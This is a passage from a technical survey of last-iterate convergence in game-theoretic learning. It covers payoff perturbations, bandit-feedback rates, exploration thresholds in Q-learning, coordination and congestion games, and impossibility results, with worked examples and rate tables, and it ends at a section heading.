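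Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026) prove in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* that plain noisy gradient steps converge with probability one to the set of equilibria in every co-coercive game that has an equilibrium. In one of their examples, two players choose real numbers x and y and receive −x²/2 − xy and −y²/2 − xy. Both components of F equal x + y, so every profile with x + y = 0 is an equilibrium. With step sizes proportional to t^(−2/3), the expected squared length of F falls as ln t/t^(1/3), so its typical length is of order t^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier last-iterate results for these games required the noise to vanish near equilibrium, whereas this result allows its variance to grow with the squared length of the strategies.

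### How long to wait before moving the anchor

For monotone games without such structure, Abe and colleagues proved convergence rates for both APMD and GABP, in which the players move the anchor every S steps. Between moves, the perturbed game is strongly monotone with constant μ, so shrinking step sizes average out the errors. After S steps, the expected squared distance to x̂ is of order ln S/S. The step size then returns to μ/(3μ² + 8L²) and shrinks again under the new anchor.

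The distance to x̂ thus shrinks only as about 1/√S, not exponentially as with exact feedback. With K intervals, the proof for GABP allows a remaining error of about 1/K³ per interval. S must therefore grow as K⁶, and the total number of steps, T = KS, as K⁷. The players then move the anchor K = T^(1/7) times, once every S = T^(6/7) steps. The gap falls as 1/K up to a logarithmic factor, so it is of order ln T/T^(1/7) in expectation. Shorter intervals would let the errors accumulate across anchors, and longer ones would leave too few moves. In 10 million steps, the players move the anchor about ten times.

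Abe and colleagues obtained a slower rate for APMD. The proof requires the error in each interval to be at most about 1/K², so S grows as K⁴ and T as K⁵. The gap falls only as 1/√K, which gives a rate of ln T/T^(1/10), with the anchor moving every T^(4/5) steps. Both theorems assume bounded gradients, and the players must know T to choose S.

If the players know T, they can do better in theory with a fixed anchor. The gap at x̂ is at most proportional to μ, and after T steps the players' distance from x̂ is of order 1/(μ√T), up to a logarithm. Choosing μ proportional to T^(−1/4) makes both errors of order T^(−1/4). But this penalty is so weak that the permitted step sizes become small, whereas the anchor-moving methods work with any constant μ. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, sketch an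 argument that removes the need to know T. They weaken a quadratic penalty as t^(−1/4), shrink the step size as t^(−3/4), and find that the length of F is of order t^(−1/4) at every step. The sketch ignores the boundaries of the strategy sets.

### Estimating a gradient from one payoff

Players who see only their payoffs have to experiment. Suppose one Cournot firm keeps its output at 3, so the other earns 6x − x² from an output of x. At x = 2 the true gradient is 2. The second firm flips a coin and produces either 2.5 or 1.5, which earns 8.75 or 6.75. To estimate the gradient, it divides the payoff by 0.5, the size of the change, and reverses the sign if it lowered its output. The two possible estimates are 17.5 and −13.5, and their average is 2.

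For a strategy with d components, the player draws a random direction z of length 1, plays x + δz and uses the estimate

(d/δ) · u(x + δz) · z.

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed payoff, the mean of u over a ball of radius δ around x. A large δ can therefore bias the estimate, although the bias is zero in the Cournot example because the payoff is quadratic. A small δ makes the estimate noisy, with variance growing as 1/δ² as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.1, the firm's two estimates are 81.9 and −77.9, which still average 2.

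A second payoff would remove most of this variance. If the firm also knew that an output of exactly 2 earns 8, it could subtract 8 before dividing, and the estimates with δ = 0.5 would be 1.5 and 2.5. That second payoff is hard to get in a game because rivals keep changing their actions. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares learning with one and two payoffs per step in games with shared linear constraints. The method adds a player who sets a price for violating the constraints. This player's payoff is linear in the price, so the enlarged game is only monotone, and the method adds a shrinking penalty for this player alone. It converges at a rate of almost t^(−1/4) with one payoff per step and almost t^(−1/2) with two.

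In strongly monotone games without shared constraints, Bravo and colleagues showed that the squared distance to equilibrium falls as T^(−1/3) when each player observes only one payoff per step. Lin and colleagues improved this to d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, by drawing experiments from an ellipsoid that always fits inside the strategy set. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the boundary is close and wide in the others, so the player avoids needlessly small experiments. No algorithm that uses only payoffs can beat d/√T, even with a single player.

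### Payoff-only learning in monotone games

In 2019, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour combined gradient estimates from single payoffs with a weakening penalty. Player i draws an action xᵢ from a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and standard deviation s, and multiplies the resulting payoff by (xᵢ − mᵢ)/s². On average, this gives the gradient of the payoff averaged over all players' random actions. The player then moves mᵢ along this estimate, with a quadratic penalty pulling it toward zero. Over time, s, the penalty strength and the step size all shrink, at rates that keep the total effect of the bias and random errors finite and the total effect of the penalty infinite.

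The means converge with probability one to a Nash equilibrium in every monotone game that has one, if the gradients are Lipschitz and the payoffs grow no faster than linearly. The paper gives no rate, but its example suggests that convergence is slow. The penalty strength in that example is t^(−1/27), which is still 0.6 after a million steps and reaches 0.1 only after 10²⁷.

Dong, Wang and Yu, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2025), obtained a rate with two regularisers. If ĝ is player i's estimated payoff gradient, the next strategy is the x that maximises

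η⟨ĝ, x⟩ − ηκ(t + 1)D_p(x, xᵗ) − D_b(x, xᵗ).

Both D terms are Bregman divergences from the current strategy xᵗ. The function b is a barrier that grows without limit at the boundary of the strategy set. It keeps the experiments feasible and helps shape the ellipsoid from which the player draws them. The function p has less curvature than the player's payoff, so uᵢ + κp is still concave in the player's own strategy. Neither term moves the equilibrium, because neither has a fixed anchor. The curvature of the payoffs pulls the players toward the equilibrium, and the growing weight on D_p slows their movement as the game goes on.

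The expected divergence D_p from the set of equilibria falls as T^(−1/4), up to logarithms, and each player's regret is at most of order T^(3/4), whatever the others do. The guarantee is narrower than it looks, for two reasons:

- The proof sketch takes F − κ∇p to be monotone, which is the relative strong monotonicity of Gao and Pavel. Concavity in each player's own strategy does not ensure this. In the game with payoffs −x²/2 − xy and −y²/2 − xy, the function p(x) = x²/2 satisfies the paper's condition with κ = 1, but F − κ∇p is not monotone.
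- A divergence behaves like a squared distance. A rate of T^(−1/4) in divergence therefore generally means only T^(−1/8) in exploitability, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out. If p is nearly flat, a small divergence says little about the distance to equilibrium.

No suitable p exists when payoffs are linear, as they are with mixed strategies. For linear payoffs, Dong and colleagues perturb the payoffs themselves with strength T^(−1/6) and prove a convergence rate of T^(−1/6) in expectation, measured with payoff gradients.

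### Why the last iterate costs more than the average

In a finite game with payoff-only feedback, each player draws an action from a mixed strategy and sees the resulting payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, the average iterate can reach an exploitability of order T^(−1/2), but *The Harder Path* proves that the last iterate cannot if neither player sees the other's actions. The proof uses a game in which the first player tries to lose as rarely as possible. The table gives the probability that the first player loses a round.

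| | Second player's action 1 | Second player's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's action 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| First player's action 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first player does not know whether the small number ε is positive or negative. At equilibrium, the second player plays each action with probability 1/2, whatever ε is. The first player plays action 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 for ε = 0.05 and 0.43 for ε = −0.05, so learning the equilibrium requires learning the sign of ε.

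When the second player mixes equally, both of the first player's actions lose exactly half the time for every ε, so the first player learns nothing about ε. If the second player's probabilities differ from an equal mix by δ, the first player's chance of losing with action 1 contains the term −2δε. Each round then provides information of order (δε)², and the first player needs a total of order 1 over all rounds.

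Suppose both players' exploitability falls as t^(−r). Then δ can be at most of order t^(−r), and the first player's information about the sign of ε after T rounds is of order ε²T^(1−2r). The first player cannot find the sign if |ε| is smaller than about T^(r−1/2), and a wrong guess leaves an exploitability of order |ε|. When |ε| is near this threshold, the exploitability is no larger than T^(−r) only if r is at most 1/4. If the second player could keep δ at 1/2, as players who care only about the average can, the first player would detect values of ε of order T^(−1/2).

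This bound applies to the root mean square of the exploitability. The bound for the mean is T^(−1/3), because players may then take large risks occasionally. If they explore at random in a fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds, exploration adds t^(−1/3) to the mean exploitability and gives them about T^(2/3) informative rounds, enough for an accuracy of T^(−1/3). *The Harder Path* uses this idea in an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. Its players must share a random number at the start so that they explore in the same rounds, and they still have to compute averages.

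### Penalties that match the lower bound

The paper's second algorithm uses an entropy penalty instead of averages. After each round, a player estimates the loss of the chosen action by dividing the observed loss by the probability of that action, and sets the other estimates to zero. The estimates are correct on average, but their variance is very large for rare actions. Mirror descent with the Kullback–Leibler divergence still works because it weights the squared error of each estimate by the action's probability. With A and B actions, the expected divergence from the perturbed equilibrium after t rounds is at most 2(A + B)/(μ²t). The distance to that equilibrium after T rounds is then at most of order 1/(μ√T), as with noisy gradients, and μ proportional to T^(−1/4) again gives a rate of T^(−1/4).

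That algorithm guarantees the rate only near a final round T that the players fix in advance. Letting μ shrink over time is the natural remedy, but Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that this works with entropy. When an equilibrium strategy gives some action probability zero, the perturbed equilibrium can approach that strategy too slowly.

In their 2026 paper, Fiegel and colleagues replaced entropy with the log-barrier, −Σₐ ln x(a). This penalty is infinite at the boundary, so the earlier bound on exploitability, μ times the range of the penalty, is infinite too. The variational inequality at x̂ gives a finite bound. It limits the gap at x̂ to μ⟨∇ψ(x̂), y − x̂⟩, which for the log-barrier equals μK minus a positive amount, where K is the total number of actions, so the gap is less than μK. With a penalty that weakens as ln t/t^(1/4), both players' strategies have an exploitability of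 order ln t/t^(1/4) in every round, with high probability. The players need neither a known final round nor a shared random number. As in their sketch for noisy gradients, the proof tracks the length of the perturbed gradient map rather than the distance to a moving x̂. Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants to be large in theory but reasonable in practice, and they extend the result to games with several moves.

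The table compares last-iterate convergence rates, omitting logarithmic factors, with error measured either by exploitability or with payoff gradients. The last column shows the factor by which the number of steps must grow to halve the error.

| Feedback and games | Method | Rate | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradients, all monotone games | APMD | T^(−1/10), in expectation | × 1,024 |
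| Noisy gradients, all monotone games | GABP | T^(−1/7), in expectation | × 128 |
| Payoff only, monotone games with linear payoffs | Dong and colleagues | T^(−1/6), in expectation | × 64 |
| Payoff only, two-player zero-sum | Playing the running average (Cai and colleagues) | T^(−1/5), with high probability | × 32 |
| Payoff only, two-player zero-sum | Log-barrier (Fiegel and colleagues, 2026) | T^(−1/4), with high probability | × 16 |
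| Payoff only, two-player zero-sum | Shared random number (*The Harder Path*) | T^(−1/3), in expectation | × 8 |

The fourth row comes from Cai and colleagues, who adapted their average-to-last-iterate reduction to payoff-only feedback. Yang Cai and others published the first rates for these games in 2023: T^(−1/8) with high probability and T^(−1/6) in expectation. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate from mixed strategies to general convex strategy sets.

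### Where the bounds do not meet

In two-player zero-sum matrix games with payoff-only feedback, the upper and lower bounds now match up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) states the optimal last-iterate rates as t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability, compared with t^(−1/2) for average iterates. The lower bound requires that players not see each other's actions. If they did, they could estimate every entry of the payoff matrix with an error of order t^(−1/2) and play the equilibrium of the estimated game, as long as they kept using every action often enough. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) confirms that last-iterate rates improve when players observe their opponents' actions.

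General monotone games are less settled. With noisy gradients, no method can guarantee a rate better than 1/√T, because a single player who earns either εx or −εx on the interval from −1 to 1 needs about σ²/ε² observations to find out which. GABP's T^(−1/7) rate is far from this limit, and so is the T^(−1/4) rate that a fixed penalty achieves when the players know T.

With payoff-only feedback, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove convergence for monotone games broadly but give no rate, while Dong and colleagues' rates require linear payoffs or extra curvature. The lower bound from *The Harder Path* does not carry over directly to the setting of Dong and colleagues, because their players observe the payoff of the whole strategy profile. For mixed strategies this is the expected payoff, which gives more information than the payoff of one randomly drawn pair of actions.

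## Games that are not monotone

The proofs so far assume that the original game is monotone, which coordination games and most games with three or more players are not. A strong enough penalty can still make learning converge in such a game, but the players cannot then weaken the penalty without losing the convergence guarantee, and they may converge to a poor outcome.

### How strong the penalty must be

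Suppose F is differentiable. Let −κ be the most negative eigenvalue that the symmetric part of its Jacobian J has at any profile, counting only directions in which players can move. Adding up the changes in F along the straight line from y to x gives

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨J(y + t(x − y))(x − y), x − y⟩ dt ≥ −κ‖x − y‖².

A quadratic penalty of strength μ adds μ‖x − y‖² to the left side, so the inner product in the perturbed game is at least (μ − κ)‖x − y‖². The perturbed game is therefore strongly monotone with constant μ − κ if μ > κ. If μ < κ, it is not monotone, because the inner product is negative for some pair of profiles. If F is Lipschitz with constant L, then κ is at most L, so any penalty with μ > L makes the game strongly monotone.

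An entropy penalty needs only half the strength. If v is a change in a mixed strategy p, its components sum to zero, and the curvature of the negative entropy along v is

Σₐ v(a)²/p(a) ≥ (Σₐ |v(a)|)² ≥ 2‖v‖².

The left inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and the right one holds because the total probability gained equals the total lost. A temperature of κ/2 is therefore enough to make the game monotone.

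When μ is above the threshold, the perturbed game has one equilibrium, and small gradient steps converge to it at a linear rate, as in a monotone game. Each player's gain from deviating is still at most μ times the range of the penalty. But the players cannot shrink this bound to zero by lowering μ, because below the threshold the perturbed game may have several equilibria, or gradient steps may not converge to any.

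### A coordination game with an entropy penalty

Two players each choose one of two actions, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose the same action with certainty, which pays each player 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. Here κ = 1, attained when both players shift towards the same action.

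With entropy penalties, the logit formula gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/μ and ln(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1)/μ.

Let a = 2p − 1 and b = 2q − 1. The equations become a = tanh(b/(2μ)) and b = tanh(a/(2μ)). Because tanh is increasing, a and b must be equal, which leaves a = tanh(a/(2μ)). The right side has slope 1/(2μ) at zero and flattens on both sides, so the only solution is a = 0 if μ ≥ 0.5, and there are three solutions if μ < 0.5.

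| Temperature μ | Equilibrium values of p | Expected payoff at the outer equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | None exist |
| 0.45 | 0.237, 0.5, 0.763 | 0.638 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.752 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | 0.958 |

When the penalty weight is 0.5 or above, learning converges from every starting point to uniform play, where the players match half the time and earn 0.5. This is the worst of the original game's three equilibria. Its exploitability is still zero, because neither player can gain by deviating alone. When the weight is below 0.5, uniform play is unstable and the outcome depends on where the players start. If their average probability of choosing the first action starts even slightly above one half, they end at the equilibrium that favours that action.

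A quadratic penalty with a uniform anchor produces a sharper change. Each player's best reply is a = b/μ, clipped to [−1, 1]. When μ is below 1, matching with certainty is an equilibrium, as is uniform play. When μ is above 1, uniform play is the only equilibrium. The best equilibrium payoff therefore drops from 1 to 0.5 as μ rises past 1.

Moving the anchor can get the players to match here. If both players' anchors lean towards the first action by α (measured in the same way as a), the perturbed equilibrium leans by αμ/(μ − 1), up to a maximum of 1. At μ = 2 the lean doubles with each update, so an initial lean of 0.01 becomes perfect matching after seven updates. The players move away from uniform play even though it is an equilibrium. The divergence inequality rules this out in a monotone game.

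### A game in which learning cycles

Without monotonicity, moving the anchor can also fail. In mismatching pennies, three players sit in a circle, and each picks a side of a coin and earns 1 if it differs from the previous player's choice. The only equilibrium is uniform play. The symmetric part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so quadratic penalties make the game monotone at μ = 1/2 and entropy penalties do so at μ = 1/4.

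At μ = 2 with quadratic penalties, the players converge to a unique perturbed equilibrium after every update of the anchor. But in the two directions with negative eigenvalues, each update multiplies the anchor's squared distance from uniform play by 1/(1 − 1/μ + 1/μ²), which is 4/3 at μ = 2. The anchors therefore spiral away from the equilibrium until a player reaches the boundary. The same happens for every μ above 1, however accurately the players solve each perturbed game.

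In mismatching pennies with a fixed entropy penalty of weight μ, uniform play attracts the players if μ is above 1/4. Below 1/4, uniform play is still the only perturbed equilibrium, but it repels the players, who keep cycling. A penalty that is too weak therefore leaves no stable outcome in this game, whereas in the coordination game it leaves several.

### Exploration rates in Q-learning dynamics

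Much of the work on these thresholds concerns Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method in which each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. In each round the player moves the estimates slightly towards the latest payoffs, then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/μ), where μ is the exploration rate. With small updates and average payoffs, the process approaches the continuous-time Q-learning dynamics, which are the replicator dynamics with an entropy penalty of strength μ. Their rest points in the interior of the strategy sets are the logit quantal response equilibria.

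Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied weighted zero-sum polymatrix games, in which the players' payoffs sum to zero after each is multiplied by that player's fixed positive weight. They proved that play converges exponentially fast to a single quantal response equilibrium for any positive exploration rates. Convergence follows because the weighted sum of the players' divergences from the equilibrium keeps falling, much as the unweighted sum does in the continuous-time proof of Perolat and colleagues. These games become monotone after the weighting, so κ is zero. Every player has to explore, because play in some of these games ends in limit cycles when only some players do.

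Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique equilibrium in any finite game if every player's exploration rate exceeds δ(N − 1), where N is the number of players. The influence bound δ is the most that one opponent's change of action can alter the payoff of any single action. The convergence condition can be much stronger than necessary. In the coordination game it requires a rate above 1, although 0.5 is enough, and in mismatching pennies it requires a rate above 2, eight times the true threshold.

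In 2024, Hussain and colleagues gave convergence conditions that depend on the network connecting the players instead of the number of players. The conditions follow from the threshold rule. In a polymatrix game, each pair of linked players k and l contributes the block −½(Aᵏˡ + (Aˡᵏ)ᵀ) to the symmetric part of the Jacobian, where Aᵏˡ is the matrix of k's payoffs against l. Let σ be the largest norm of Aᵏˡ + (Aˡᵏ)ᵀ over all links. It is zero if every pair plays a zero-sum game and grows as the interests of linked players align. Let G be the network's adjacency matrix and ‖G‖ its largest eigenvalue. Then κ is at most ½σ‖G‖, so an exploration rate above ½σ‖G‖ guarantees convergence. Hussain and colleagues state this condition for networks in which every link carries the same game. For other networks, they state a looser condition that replaces ‖G‖ with the largest number of neighbours any player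 has.

The table applies both theorems to 101 players who each play the coordination game with every neighbour and use the same strategy against all of them. In this case the exact threshold is ½‖G‖.

| Network | ‖G‖ | Exact threshold | 2024 condition | 2023 condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Star, with one player linked to all others | 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Every pair linked | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

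In a ring, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of players. When every pair is linked, it grows in proportion to that number, but so do the payoffs, which can reach 100 here. If players instead received the average payoff per opponent, the threshold would be 0.5, as it is for two players. In all three networks, players above the threshold match each neighbour only half the time.

Random networks behave similarly. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, linked each pair of players with a fixed probability and used the expected number of neighbours to bound ‖G‖. In their simulations, learning converged with 200 players when links were few, whereas an earlier study without a network structure had found failures at low exploration rates with as few as five players. Their sufficient exploration rate, σ‖G‖, is twice the 2024 one and four times what the coordination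 game needs.

### What happens below the threshold

*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) studies games with random payoffs and many actions. A parameter Γ sets how closely the players' payoffs agree, from −1 in zero-sum games to N − 1 when all N players have identical payoffs. The paper calculates the critical exploration rate, rescaled for the number of actions, in the limit of infinitely many actions. This rescaled rate rises with both Γ and the number of players. With many players, it is roughly twice as high for identical payoffs as for zero-sum games.

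Below the critical rate, the type of failure depends on Γ. Simulated players with aligned interests converged to different fixed points from different starts, and players with opposed interests behaved chaotically. When Γ was close to zero, limit cycles sometimes appeared. With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs do not prevent these failures, because any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the others' total. The guarantee of Leonardos and colleagues covers only games that split into pairwise interactions.

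Cycling is not always worse for the players. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras proved that in polymatrix games the long-run total payoff of non-convergent learning is at least the total at equilibrium if the players have no regret and their average strategies converge to the equilibrium. Players without regret earn at least as much as their average strategy would have earned in the same rounds. Since payoffs are linear in each opponent's strategy, those earnings average to the payoff when everyone plays their average strategy, which converges to the equilibrium payoff. In mismatching pennies, the three players earn 1.5 in total at equilibrium, but 2 whenever they play pure strategies that are not all the same. In random games with five or seven players, the total payoff generally fell as exploration rose, though not in every game.

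### Penalties for coordination and congestion games

A penalty can be designed to cancel only the negative eigenvalues. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, do this for games in which n players choose among the same resources, such as roads, and the cost of each resource rises with its load. Suppose that a road with ℓ users costs each of them c + βℓ. The Jacobian for that road has the eigenvalue (n − 1)β when all players change their probabilities of using it together, and −β when their changes sum to zero. Their consensus penalty is

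(ρ/2) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m‖², where m is the average of all the players' strategies.

It has no curvature when all players move together and adds curvature ρ in the other directions, which raises −β to ρ − β. With several roads, the game is therefore strongly monotone if ρ exceeds the largest β. If the cost increments vary with the load, the required ρ is larger.

This penalty depends on the other players' strategies, unlike an ordinary payoff perturbation. It is zero when all players use the same strategy, so it does not move the symmetric equilibrium. Each player can estimate the penalty's gradient from the loads on the roads they use. Learning converges, and at every step t the expected gain from deviating is of order t^(−1/3).

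The symmetric equilibrium can be worse than the others. Suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the number of drivers on it. If the drivers take different roads, each has a travel time of 1. At the symmetric equilibrium, they choose at random and their average travel time is 1.5. The consensus penalty makes this equilibrium stable and removes the two better ones.

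Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, use a penalty to choose among equilibria. Their players share a benefit and bear individual costs, which they may perceive with the biases people show in choices under risk. A penalty on the shared benefit makes the game's potential strictly concave and leaves a single equilibrium, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game with an error that depends on the penalty. Their learning method repeatedly maximises a simpler function that lies below the potential and touches it at the current strategies. It converges exponentially fast, even when payoffs are not smooth. The method does not extend to the matching game above, whose potential is shaped like a saddle, because a weak penalty can make a potential strictly concave only if it was already concave.

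### Convergence without monotonicity or a penalty

Some games that are not monotone need no penalty at all. In harmonic games, which may have a non-convex set of equilibria, optimistic learning converges at a linear rate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues rely on a weighted form of the Minty condition: for some interior equilibrium x⋆ and positive weights mᵢ,

Σᵢ mᵢ⟨Fᵢ(x), xᵢ − xᵢ⋆⟩ = 0 for every profile x.

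The gradients may therefore violate the monotonicity inequality for some pairs of profiles, as long as they never push the players away from x⋆ in this weighted sense. In mismatching pennies, however, they push the players away from uniform play.

Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization*, proved that continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader with a quadratic regulariser also converges to a Nash equilibrium without a payoff penalty in every finite potential game, including the coordination game. In the coordination game the players usually end up matching, so an entropy penalty above the threshold leaves them worse off. The guarantee depends on the payoffs being polynomials. For a certain function that is infinitely differentiable but not analytic, meaning that near some point it does not equal its Taylor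 series, the same rule continually raises the value but never comes close to satisfying the first-order conditions. The rule uses the sum of all past gradients, so large negative gradients from earlier can keep outweighing a positive current one.

### An impossibility theorem

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-player game with three actions per player in which no learning rule from a broad class is Nash convergent. The class consists of rules that determine the next strategies continuously from the current ones, without randomness or memory, and for which every Nash equilibrium is a resting point. A rule is Nash convergent if there is a continuous function V that decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

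The equilibria of this game form a closed loop of six segments in the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles. The strategy space has no holes, so one can stretch a disc across the loop. If a Nash-convergent rule existed and every point of the disc followed it, the loop would stay still, because its points are equilibria, while the rest of the disc would end up inside a thin tube around the loop. But no disc that fills the loop fits inside such a tube, so no such rule exists.

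A monotone game cannot serve as the counterexample, because its equilibria form a convex set and a loop is not convex. The theorem also leaves open other routes to equilibrium:

- In a nondegenerate game, which has only isolated equilibria, a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium is Nash convergent. Someone must find that equilibrium first, which is itself a hard computation.
- Random rules can succeed. Jumping to a uniformly random profile at each step eventually reaches an approximate equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.
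- A penalty of fixed strength above the threshold makes play converge in this game too, but to a perturbed equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility theorem to ε-equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, and to a set of games that is not negligibly small. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, puts the largest such ε at about 0.09 for payoffs between 0 and 1. The extension assumes that every ε-equilibrium is a resting point, which is not true of learning with a penalty because the penalty moves players away from most approximate equilibria.

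In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that the definition of convergence is strict, and that a convergent rule exists even for the counterexample if V may take different values at different equilibria in the same connected set. They conjecture that the real barrier is computational. They suspect that a rule that converges to an equilibrium in every game, and whose steps are each easy to compute, would make Nash equilibria easy to compute in general, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The known hardness of computing equilibria doesn't prove this, because such a rule might need exponentially many steps. The paper does prove that no such rule can have an easily computed V unless PPAD and CLS, two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different, are equal.

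An older theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell applies more directly to gradient learning. It shows that uncoupled rules, in which a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, fail to reach the Nash equilibrium in some games even when it is unique. Gradient steps and mirror descent are uncoupled, with or without a payoff perturbation.

### Sequential games in the wrong variables

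A two-player zero-sum game with several moves can lose monotonicity merely through the choice of variables. Suppose one player can stop, which pays 3, or continue and then choose left, which pays 4, or right, which pays 0. An opponent with no choices pays these amounts. Let a be the probability of continuing and b the probability of then choosing left. The expected payoff is

3 + a(4b − 3).

In the sequence form, the variables are s = a, the probability of continuing, and t = ab, the probability of continuing and then going left. The payoff becomes 3 − 3s + 4t, which is linear, and the constraints 0 ≤ t ≤ s ≤ 1 define a convex set. With an active opponent, the payoff is linear in each player's sequence-form strategy, so the game is monotone.

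In terms of a and b, the Jacobian of F has eigenvalues 4 and −4. Suppose the player always stops and would choose left half the time if they continued. Raising a alone lowers the payoff, and changing b alone has no effect, so a player who follows the gradient stays there and earns 3 instead of 4. In the sequence form, the same player can improve by moving s and t together towards 1.

Adding the penalty (μ/2)[(a − ½)² + (b − ½)²] does not remove this trap for any μ up to 2. The threshold rule guarantees a unique equilibrium only when μ is above 4. At μ = 5 the player continues with probability 0.7 and always goes left, earning 3.7, so the strong penalty improves the result here, unlike in the coordination game. Sokota and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by using the sequence form, and Perolat and colleagues do so by weighting the scores at each decision point.

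Neural networks add another change of variables. Even in matching pennies, if each player's probability of heads is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single trainable weight, the payoff is no longer linear in the player's parameter. Depending on the opponent's strategy, it is convex instead of concave for positive or for negative θ. The entropy penalty is not convex in θ either. Its gradient with respect to θ is μp(1 − p)θ, which is only 0.00045μ at θ = 10, so the penalty has little effect on a player who is almost certain to show heads. Its gradient with respect to p at the same point is 10μ.

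Many weights in a neural network affect more than one decision, so changing the strategy at one decision point also changes it at others. The convergence theorems for perturbed games are for steps that change the probabilities directly, so they apply to network training only to the extent that each weight update changes the strategies as the corresponding step would.

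## Simulations in small games with known equilibria

In a small game, a computer can store every strategy as a table of probabilities and calculate its exploitability exactly. Simulations can therefore show whether learning behaves as the theorems predict at practical step sizes, many of which the theorems don't cover. They also roughly indicate the constants that a rate such as 1/T leaves out. They cannot show what happens when a neural network stores the strategies, or confirm a worst-case rate, because a randomly drawn game is rarely the worst case. The researchers who proposed each method also ran its comparisons with rival methods, so the results depend partly on how they chose the settings.

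### Paths to a perturbed equilibrium

Perolat and colleagues plotted continuous-time learning in biased matching pennies, first without a perturbation and then with penalties of strength 0.5, 1 and 10. Without a perturbation, the players circled the equilibrium, where both choose their first action with probability 0.846. With a perturbation, they settled at a different point. At strength 0.5, they choose their first actions with probabilities 0.765 and 0.892 at that point, and the summed exploitability is 0.25, slightly more than half its value at strength 1.

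The players' path also depends on the penalty strength μ. Near the perturbed equilibrium, the game rotates the players around it while the penalty pulls them in at rate μ. After one full turn, 16 percent of their distance from the equilibrium remains at μ = 0.5, and about 3 percent at μ = 1. At μ = 10 they move almost straight to it. A weak penalty therefore gives a small error, but the players spiral for longer.

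Abe and colleagues ran a similar test in their work on asymmetric perturbation, using a version of rock-paper-scissors where one of the three winning matches pays 3 and the other two pay 1. At equilibrium, each player uses the three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They used quadratic penalties of strength 1.5, a step size of 0.002 and several starting points. Without penalties, the players' strategies cycled. With penalties on both players, the strategies settled far from equilibrium. When only the first player had a penalty, that player's strategy converged to the equilibrium.

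The table gives the exact solutions of these perturbed games. The gain is what the opponent could earn with a best reply to the first player's strategy, and it would be zero at equilibrium.

| Strength μ | First player's strategy, both penalised | Opponent's gain | First player's strategy, only first penalised | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.243, 0.592, 0.165) | 0.078 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 |
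| 1.5 | (0.323, 0.543, 0.134) | 0.189 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.397, 0.425, 0.178) | 0.219 | (0.275, 0.525, 0.2) | 0.075 |

In Abe and colleagues' plots, the first player's equilibrium strategy stays unchanged up to μ = 2.5, and a short calculation confirms this threshold. It remains optimal only if the opponent has a strategy against which the payoffs exactly balance the penalty. The opponent's strategy would have to be (0.2 + 0.08μ, 0.6, 0.2 − 0.08μ), whose last entry becomes negative when μ exceeds 2.5.

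The opponent is easier to exploit when only one player is penalized. At μ = 1.5 the opponent's strategy is (0.32, 0.6, 0.08), against which the first player could earn 0.24, compared with 0.189 when both players are penalized.

### Why the step size matters in comparisons

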